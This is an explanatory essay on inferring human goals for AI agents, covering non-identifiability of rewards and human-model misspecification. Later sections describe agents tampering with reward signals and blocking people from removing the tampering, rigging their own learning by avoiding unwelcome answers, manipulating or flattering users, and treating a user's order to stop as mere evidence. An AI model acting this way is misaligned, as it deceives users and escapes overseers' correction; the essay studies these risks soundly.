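| What she values | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Short journeys | Sensibly, with ordinary habits and slips |
| Long journeys | Anti-rationally, so that she pursues the opposite of what she values |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores her values |
| Doing exactly what she does | By taking whatever has the highest immediate reward |

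Negating both the reward and the planner in the first pair gives the second pair. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. An agent that acts on a reward from such a list could lose at least half of the maximum possible loss.

The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which here means preferring the pair with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this favours the wrong pairs, because a short program can turn a description of her behaviour into either of the last two pairs, while the first also has to specify when and how badly she errs. A realistic planner would need many details of this kind. In one study they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

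Suppose the realistic pair takes 100 more bits to describe than the behaviour alone, and a degenerate pair takes 20 more. A prior that halves with every extra bit, like the one Bengio and colleagues described for the Scientist AI in 2025, then favours the degenerate pair by 2⁸⁰ to one, or about 10²⁴ to one. Evidence about behaviour never changes these odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

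Favouring simpler explanations works slightly better against the anti-rational pair. If the two minus signs take five bits, the opposite goal gets about 3 per cent of the probability that the two pairs share. The opposite goal would still be a problem for an agent that plans for the worst case. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes minimising the worst-case loss over the rewards that fit the evidence. If both R and −R fit, the agent would do nothing, because any gain under one is an equal loss under the other.

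The proof that degenerate pairs are simple holds for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that a realistic pair is much more complex, and they support this partly by pointing to the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

### Assumptions that select a goal

People routinely agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a reasonable goal or decision.

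One such assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want. The formula related to PreDCA incorporates this assumption by giving more weight to goals that a person achieves well. This makes −R very improbable, since almost any random policy would serve −R better than the person does.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more detailed assumption, called resource rationality, that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. Habits then make sense as a way to avoid effortful planning, and a decision made after long thought is better evidence of what someone wants than a quick one. They think this may avoid the problem with a simplicity prior. The assumption would probably work well for the booking site, but someone still has to decide how much thought is enough.

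*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) similarly lets β vary with how reliable each piece of feedback is likely to be. Suppose the woman spent a second on each of her 14 flexible bookings and a minute on each of the six basic ones. If the agent uses a β of 0.1 for the quick choices and 3 for the slow ones, the log-odds are 14 × 0.1 − 6 × 3 = −16.6. The same bookings now favour the basic fare by about 16 million to one, so the inferred goal depends almost entirely on the rule for deciding which choices to trust.

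Developers could also learn how people err from tasks where the reward is already known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) suggests. For example, researchers have estimated people's driving skill by assuming that nobody wants to hit obstacles. The agent then has to assume that people err in similar ways elsewhere. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that an observer can identify the reward exactly if they know one policy whose expected reward is zero in every situation, which they also can't learn from behaviour alone.

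Another possibility is to look at how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting with great confidence. She calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She might want to win his money and have judged from the cards that she is ahead. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he is ahead. These two possible rewards are exact opposites. If Alice were a program, reading its code would show whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the reader knows what each variable refers to, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled.

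The easiest evidence to collect is what people say about their own mistakes. If the woman says she never meant to pay for flexible fares, most people would believe her and treat the 14 bookings as slips. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that such statements can settle harder cases. They cite a study in which the order of questions changed how people described their values, and another in which hearing an argument changed some people's minds about which choice was rational. People also tend to overlook their own biases. And a statement is a kind of behaviour, so an anti-rational person with the opposite goal would say the same thing. Believing the woman is therefore also a normative assumption, though few people would object to it here.

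### Human models that are nearly right

Any practical human model will contain some errors, so it matters which ones are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify the harmless ones for an observer with unlimited data. They find none for a model that assumes perfect choices, but many for the Boltzmann model. An observer using the Boltzmann model will infer a reward with the same best policies as the true one, as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often. The woman on the booking site breaks this condition, because the fare she books most often isn't the one she wants.

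The guarantee is weaker for an agent that must choose among second-best policies, perhaps because the best one is unavailable. The inferred reward ranks all policies correctly only if the model is right about everything except β. Both guarantees also require the right discount factor γ and a correct account of where each action leads. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that a nearly correct γ would give a nearly correct result.

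*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that slightly wrong assumptions can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all policies the same way. If the assumed discount factor γ differs at all from the true one, the worst-case error is at least 0.5, which they consider very large. The same is true of small errors about where actions lead.

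A small error in the discount factor γ can have a large effect. Suppose a reward function gives a traveller 900 points for entering an airport lounge and subtracts 1,000 when she leaves one step later. If γ is 0.9, the later penalty is worth 900 at the time of entry, so the two cancel. An observer who assumes this γ treats reward functions with and without these two numbers as interchangeable. If the traveller's γ is really 0.91, the penalty is worth 910, and she loses 10 points on each visit. Multiplying both numbers by a thousand multiplies the loss by a thousand. Published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an estimate within 0.01 of the true value would be very good.

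These are worst cases, and few people's values contain huge rewards that almost cancel out. Skalse and Abate note that excluding such rewards in advance might restore the guarantees, but then developers have to be sure they haven't excluded the true reward. The results show that a developer can't infer the size of the error in the goal from the size of the error in the human model, but they don't show that inference usually fails.

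An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw a cheaper, larger packet concludes that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

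Researchers tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In small simulated worlds, a person showed the robot the best path she could think of, and the robot inferred from it how much she minded lava and delay. The researchers then compared the reward the robot earned with what it would have earned if it had known her real options.

| What the robot got wrong | Average loss |
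|---|---|
| It overlooked some of her options, but both knew the best path | 0.04 |
| It imagined extra options, but both knew the best path | −0.04 |
| It imagined extra options, including a best path that she didn't have | 0.23 |
| It imagined a best path that she didn't have and also overlooked some of her real options | 2.06 |

The first two losses cancel, and Freedman and colleagues prove that they must under certain symmetry conditions. In the last case, where the person's choice can be the worst path on the robot's list, the largest loss was 24.7. In one example, the person could choose only between two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained her path and several better ones, so the robot concluded that she wanted long walks through lava.

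The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so most mistakes did no harm. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume too many options rather than too few, which makes the worst case less likely. But they mostly chose the options at random, whereas real people overlook things in systematic ways. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that earlier research on human models assumes a person's policy stays fixed, although people are often still learning what works. People's preferences can also change.

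### Concepts that belong to the person's own world model

Even an agent with a perfect model of a person might not know what that person's goal refers to. In the essay *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth observes that people care about things they infer rather than perceive. A man may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to be living happily somewhere. He wants this to be true, not merely to believe it, and he may never find out. His goal depends on a hidden variable in his world model, and an agent that wants to help him has to find the part of the real world that matches this variable.

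Some human concepts are fairly easy to match to concepts in the agent's own world model. "Tree" refers to a pattern that appears all over the Earth and helps with prediction, so even a machine with a very different world model would probably recognise it. Other concepts have no match. Suppose a man wants the ghosts in his house to be happy. If the agent plans with his world model, its predictions about the house will be wrong. If it plans with its own more accurate model, nothing in that model corresponds to a happy ghost. It could follow his instructions about the ghosts, try to give him what he would want if he stopped believing in them, or leave the matter alone, but better predictions about the house wouldn't help it choose.

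An agent can also confuse what a person values with the person's estimate of it. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which is best. Some of the worlds contain a mass killing, which the viewer notices only when the pictures include news reports of it. The AI therefore learns that people prefer that mass killings stay out of the news.

Behaviour gives little evidence about how much a person values things that their choices don't affect. People may value the happiness of strangers they will never meet, but nothing they do reveals this. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of someone who values not having a scorpion in the bedroom but has never had occasion to show it. The paper proposes inferring such values from other values. Someone who wants to avoid pain, for example, presumably doesn't want the scorpion.

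Language offers a partial solution. The human text used to train a network contains "happy" in millions of sentences, and LawZero's plan relies on such words to connect the Predictor's hidden variables to people's concepts. This should work well for concepts that match something in the world, but some concepts split into separate meanings as technology changes. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives the example of transparency. A system once seemed transparent if it explained its reasoning clearly. Then systems learned to give clear explanations that don't reflect how they reached their answers, so "transparent" could mean clear or faithful. Text from before the split may not show which meaning people would choose.

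### People without a single utility function

Most of the methods so far assume that a person has a reward or utility function for the agent to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. They describe someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one with no political freedom. She may prefer neither, without finding them equally good. If they were equal for her, an extra £100 a year in one country would decide her choice, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this because it gives each country a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have such gaps in their preferences.

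If a person's preferences don't fit a utility function, a program that assumes one will still return one, and will treat her changes of mind as indifference or carelessness. More observations will narrow the posterior around numbers that don't describe any preference she has.

Because reward functions score one step at a time, they also can't easily express a wish to keep a promise unless the description of each step includes the promise. A utility function over whole histories can express this, but is too flexible. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, if someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly that sequence explains the purchases as well as a preference for apples does.

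One proposal is to model choices in stages. A person first judges the options by separate values, such as freedom and security, then weighs these against each other where possible, and then acts. An agent with this kind of model could recognise when it has reached a choice the person hasn't settled, and show her the conflict instead of resolving it by calculation.

Spizzirri argues that scoring values separately only postpones the problem. When the agent has to act, it must weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision doesn't scale. Spizzirri also argues that assistance games move the gap between what people do and what they ought to want without closing it, because the assumption that people have a utility function is itself normative. On this view, a specification of values becomes dangerous when it stops changing in response to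 the people and processes it governs.

This objection is much stronger for an agent that acts widely and for a long time than for one that books flights. Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a limited, supervised tool. A traveller may clearly want to reach Lisbon by eight without having a complete ranking of all possible lives.

### What an honest world model can settle

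A general world model such as LawZero's Predictor has a better chance of avoiding the booking mistake than a small program does, because it isn't limited to a fixed list of explanations. It could learn about defaults from psychologists' experiments and about this woman from her complaints.

The Predictor may also partly overcome the problem raised by Armstrong and Mindermann. Its data would include countless remarks in which people attribute goals and mistakes to one another, and a short explanation of those remarks probably requires the ordinary idea of a goal. The Predictor would then learn the normative assumptions that people share. Bengio and colleagues rely on a related but untested premise, that factual explanations will be favoured because one hidden fact can explain many records. What the Predictor learned would also reflect people's disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research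 in which Americans and Indians systematically explained the same behaviour differently.

Suppose the Predictor nevertheless gets every fact about the woman right. She keeps the flexible fare 70 per cent of the time. If she stopped to think, she would choose the basic one. If her trip fell through, she would be glad to have the flexible one. She would rather not think about fares at all. All four statements can be true at once, and an honest Predictor could give each a probability close to 1, but they favour different bookings. As with the flight to Lisbon, the designers' wording of the goal G determines which booking the agent makes.

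More evidence about her can't settle the wording, because the Predictor already has the facts. Bengio and colleagues limit their case for accuracy to claims that are definitely true or false, and say that the system "has no guarantee of convergence to the moral truth". When the choice is about a fare, the agent can ask her which rule to follow, and her answer will usually be good enough. It is less clear whom to ask when her answer would change between morning and night, or when acting on her considered view would harm her.

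## Agents that change the people or the evidence they learn from

If a woman agrees to flexible fares at midnight but refuses them in the morning, an assistant that chooses when to ask her has some control over what it learns. An agent's actions also affect what people see, say and eventually want. If its goal comes from those people, its actions can change that goal, which we have mostly treated as fixed until now. This can happen even if nobody designed the agent to manipulate people. If one version of the goal is easier to satisfy than another, a plan that leads to the easier version can score higher.

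### Mistaking the message for what it reports

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts with a thought experiment, which Cohen also explains in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the display, a program reads the number, and an agent learns which actions raise it.

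Two explanations fit everything the agent has seen. The reward may depend on the number on the box or on whatever number is in front of the camera. The agent can test this by holding up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. The camera then reads 1, as the second explanation predicted. Every such test supports the second explanation, because the agent only receives the camera's reading. Its best plan is then to keep the paper in place and stop people from removing it.

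The argument rests on six assumptions about a sufficiently advanced agent. Most of them also apply to an agent that maximises inferred intentions instead of reward.

| Assumption | Does it apply to an agent that pursues inferred intentions? |
|---|---|
| It thinks of explanations for its environment at least as well as people do | Yes, since a general world model is built for this |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Yes, if it expects to learn more about the goal, but not if it acts on a fixed posterior |
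| It has no strong bias against the idea that the signal itself is the goal | Perhaps not, because its human model treats words as evidence of something else |
| It can test the two explanations cheaply | Not if the goal is a past intention, which no new experiment can change |
| It can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, given enough possible actions | Yes, since this concerns ability and not the kind of goal |
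| It can probably beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win | Yes, for the same reason |

The second assumption fits poorly with assistance games, because an agent has a reason to wait for a person's decision only if it values learning. The fourth assumption gives only partial protection. An agent that can't run the test keeps both explanations and acts on their average, so it may still put some effort into controlling the signal.

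The third assumption makes the most difference. Suppose the assistant sends itself a message in the woman's name, saying "Thank you, that was perfect". It knows that it wrote the message and that the message would be equally likely whatever she wanted, so its posterior doesn't change and it gains nothing. This protection fails if, in the agent's world model, "what she wants" has come to mean "what she is recorded as wanting", the possible confusion described earlier in LawZero's Predictor.

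It can also fail when the agent doesn't know that a signal is corrupt. *CIRL Wireheading*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an example with two states of the world. A household version would be a robot that hears its owner correctly upstairs, but whose microphone turns "come up" into "stay there" in the basement. The owner wants the robot upstairs and keeps calling it, but the best explanation of what it hears is that she prefers it to be in the basement. She can't correct this while it is upstairs, because in the example she has no way to send it to the basement and so can't show that she rejects that option. The robot could wait for several sources to agree before trusting what it learns in any one place, but the post points out that a group of places with matching errors would still fool it.

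### Steering towards the easier goal

An agent can also influence what it learns by choosing which signals to receive, even if it receives each one correctly. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. In its example, a child will adopt the career recommended by whichever parent they ask first. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10 if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1 if medicine is. If the child knows that their mother would say "banker" and their father "doctor", they ask their mother.

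The child would ask the mother even if doing so subtracted 1 from the reward, since 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. Yet asking the father would have given 1 more reward whether banking or medicine was the right career. The child accepts this certain loss to end up with the goal that yields more reward.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't push it in any direction on average. In simplified form, for every reward function R, the sum over possible histories h

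Σₕ P(h | π) × P(R | h)

must be the same for every policy π. Dewey relied on this property when he argued that a value learner couldn't raise the expected probability of a convenient goal.

Suppose the woman is equally likely to want a flexible fare or not. In the morning she answers truthfully, but at midnight she says yes 80 per cent of the time even when she doesn't want one. An assistant that takes her answers at face value expects a 50 per cent chance of concluding that she wants flexibility if it asks in the morning, and a 90 per cent chance if it asks at midnight. If flexible fares are easier to find, it will wait until midnight to ask.

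If the assistant knows how she answers at midnight, a yes raises its probability from 0.5 to only 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, and a no lowers it to 0. A yes has probability 0.9, so the expected probability after asking is 0.9 × 0.56, or 0.5, the same as before. The only reason for the assistant to prefer one hour is that it learns more in the morning.

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that reverses the reward without affecting which side it plays. Either way, there is a 50% chance that the goal is a win for white, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the reward because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

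The stronger condition is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent only finds out what they are:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The agent's actions then affect how soon it learns the goal, but not which goal there is to learn. The career example meets this condition if both parents always agree. An assistance game meets it too, because chance fixes the person's reward at the start, but only if the agent's human model is right. The assistant that takes midnight answers at face value has a human model that lets it rig the result.

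Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on the career problem in a small grid, where each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. One kind of agent adopted the first parent's answer. The other pursued the answer the mother would give, whether or not it asked her. The researchers counted the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent knows in advance | Agent that adopts the first answer | Agent that pursues what the mother would say |
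|---|---|---|
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to be told "banker", then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money: expects 4.9, really gets −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Nothing, as all four combinations are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer: expects 5.2, really gets 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

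The case in the second row is the most worrying for deference. The agent can predict the answer, but its goal changes only if it receives the answer, so it does better by never asking. An observer might mistake this for confidence, when the agent is avoiding an answer it expects to be unfavorable.

### Changing what the person wants

An agent with a perfect model of a human can still have a reason to change that human. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob hates them at first and rates them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates them at +100. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, three steps of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system makes him a believer.

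Bob originally wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, but later he wants it always to show him the material, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of preferences. Better inference doesn't help, because the system already knows exactly what both versions of Bob want.

Most people would side with the original Bob. But the paper points out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers, such as one where the system gives music lessons to a child who hates them at first and is later glad of them. The mathematics is the same in both stories, so it can't determine which change is legitimate. Choosing between the earlier and later preferences is therefore a normative decision, and designers who don't make it openly still make it implicitly when they choose a training method.

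The paper compares eight possible objectives, and each has a serious drawback.

| Whose preferences count | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | Locks in views the person might have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people to develop better ones |
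| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| The person's at the next step only | Limits ability, and still allows influence that works at once |
| One "correct" set | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often allows only inaction |

Fixing the goal at the start doesn't always remove an AI's reason to change the person. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him, and once he becomes a poet, he hates being one. The AI keeps encouraging him because only his original preferences count.

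Changing how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably help either. Making Bob a believer brings a benefit only from the third step, so a system that plans one step ahead wouldn't convert him. But that system would show people clickbait, which raises engagement immediately and erodes their trust later. A system that plans further ahead would avoid the clickbait but would convert Bob.

The last objective in the table allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as having no AI. This would permit a change that every version welcomes, such as teaching someone a skill they will always be glad to have. In Bob's case, the objective allows only the policy of doing nothing.

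### Training on the reactions of users

The standard way of training language models on human ratings comes closest to counting the preferences people end up with. People rate an answer after reading it, so if it has changed their minds, the rating reflects their new preferences. Flattering people, sounding authoritative and leaving out bad news can all raise the rating.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites two 2024 experiments, by Wen and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues, as evidence that optimising for human feedback teaches language models to mislead people. Bengio and colleagues cite a related 2026 example from Cheng and colleagues on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users, which can harm psychologically vulnerable people by confirming dangerous beliefs or plans.

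*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measured how often models use manipulative tactics in conversations about public policy. The most common were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on other groups. A language model acting as judge found signs of manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of responses when researchers explicitly steered the model towards manipulation, and in 8.8 per cent when the steering was not explicit. The second figure suggests that models don't need explicit instructions to use such tactics. But the study didn't train models on the reactions of the people they talked to, so it can't show whether such training makes manipulation more common. Testing this would require comparing a model before and after the training, and checking whether its users' views had changed.

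### When hiding information helps

Emmons and colleagues study assistance games in which neither player sees everything. They prove that a well-meaning agent may still hide things from people, so a gap in what an agent shows them isn't always a warning.

The assistant in such a game often has good reason to reveal bad news. In one example, it installs software on a remote machine, and the installation works half the time. The user can then do nothing, which is worth 0, or run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. If she can't tell whether the installation worked, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant turns on error messages first, she runs the experiment only when the software is there, which is worth 0.5 on average. A system trained only to get good ratings might hide the errors.

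But suppose the user asks for a list of available versions of the software, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on her machine. If it can't talk to her, the best it can do is leave out the versions that won't work. She then picks one that does, without needing to know that the assistant removed anything.

People's mistakes can give an assistant another reason to withhold information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary identifies the better setting, while the full manual also gives its value. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, so under the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 she chooses it 98 per cent of the time, for an average value of about 3.93. With the manual, she chooses it almost always when it is worth 7 but only 73 per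 cent of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of about 3.86. The assistant therefore does slightly better by giving her the summary.

The third reason is harder to defend. An assistant trying to learn which kind of computer a user prefers can present two similar machines as if they were of different kinds and watch which one she picks. It uses her choice to serve her better later, but it has misled her to get that information.

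Emmons and colleagues prove that the first and third reasons disappear if the person and the assistant can freely tell each other everything. In practice, explanations take time and people misunderstand them. In a simulated shopping game, the assistant could pass on what only it knew by hiding products, but hiding them also destroyed information that only the person had. The assistant's incentive to hide products grew with the amount of private information it had.

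How much hiding versions helps also depends on whether the user knows the assistant's rule. If she knows that it removes only versions that won't work, she learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Otherwise, as far as she can tell, the assistant could be removing whatever is inconvenient for it. An assistant that can talk should therefore at least say that it has left something out, and why.

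### Putting the goal out of the agent's reach

LawZero's consequence-invariant training on a fixed dataset gives the Predictor no incentive to influence people, but the scaffold can still have one. Suppose the scaffold's goal G is "the user is happy with the trip when she gets home". The Predictor may correctly assign G a higher probability if the assistant first persuades her to expect very little. A scaffold that picks the highest-scoring action will then lower her expectations.

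A fixed dataset also delays correction, because what the woman says today can't fix an error in the Predictor itself until developers train a new version. By then, the assistant may have spent months influencing the people whose words go into the new dataset. Bengio and colleagues require that the dataset not be adversarially curated. An agent that has been choosing what people see and talk about could break that requirement even if no person tampered with the data.

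Designers can protect the goal more directly by defining it as what the user intended at a fixed time. What she had in mind when she typed the request at nine o'clock is a fact about the past, so nothing the agent does later can change it. If the human model is right, this makes the learning process uninfluenceable. The agent can still learn from corrections that tell it what she meant at nine, such as "No, not that airport" said at ten.

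A goal fixed at nine o'clock leaves no room for a change of mind. If someone cancels the dinner at ten and she no longer wants to go to Lisbon, it is still true that at nine she wanted to go. Designers could let each new instruction replace the old goal, but this creates a new problem when the agent plans past ten o'clock. If it pursues only the nine o'clock goal, it has a reason to prevent the next instruction. If it aims to satisfy whichever goal is current, it has a reason to influence what she says. This hardly matters for a booking that takes a minute. For an assistant that works for her for years, a dated goal is the objective in the third row of the table of objectives, which risks locking her in to what she wanted earlier.

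The remaining remedy is to ask what people would have wanted without the agent. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. An agent told to maximise whatever will be in the envelope in an hour can write the note itself. An agent told to maximise what would have been in the envelope in an hour, if nobody had switched it on, again can't influence its goal, because forging a note doesn't change what the note would have said. The agent in the grid that pursued what the mother would say worked this way.

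This version allows people to change their minds, as long as they would have done so without the agent. But the goal then depends on a world without the agent, which nobody can observe, so nobody can check the agent's conclusions about it. The longer the agent runs, the less the real world resembles that one. The method also excludes good influence. If an AI tutor or a therapist's chatbot helped someone to want better things, those new wants would not count toward its goal.

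Complaints about the agent also carry less weight. If the assistant starts deleting the wrong files and the woman tells it to stop, she is saying something she would never have said if nobody had switched it on. The assistant can treat her objection as evidence of what she would have wanted if it had stayed off, but not as a binding order.

An agent with a protected goal can therefore still learn from correction when the correction is evidence about that goal. But if the mistake is in the prior, the human model or the wording, people have to change the learning process itself. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to decide many things in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be almost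 unriggable and still easy to modify.
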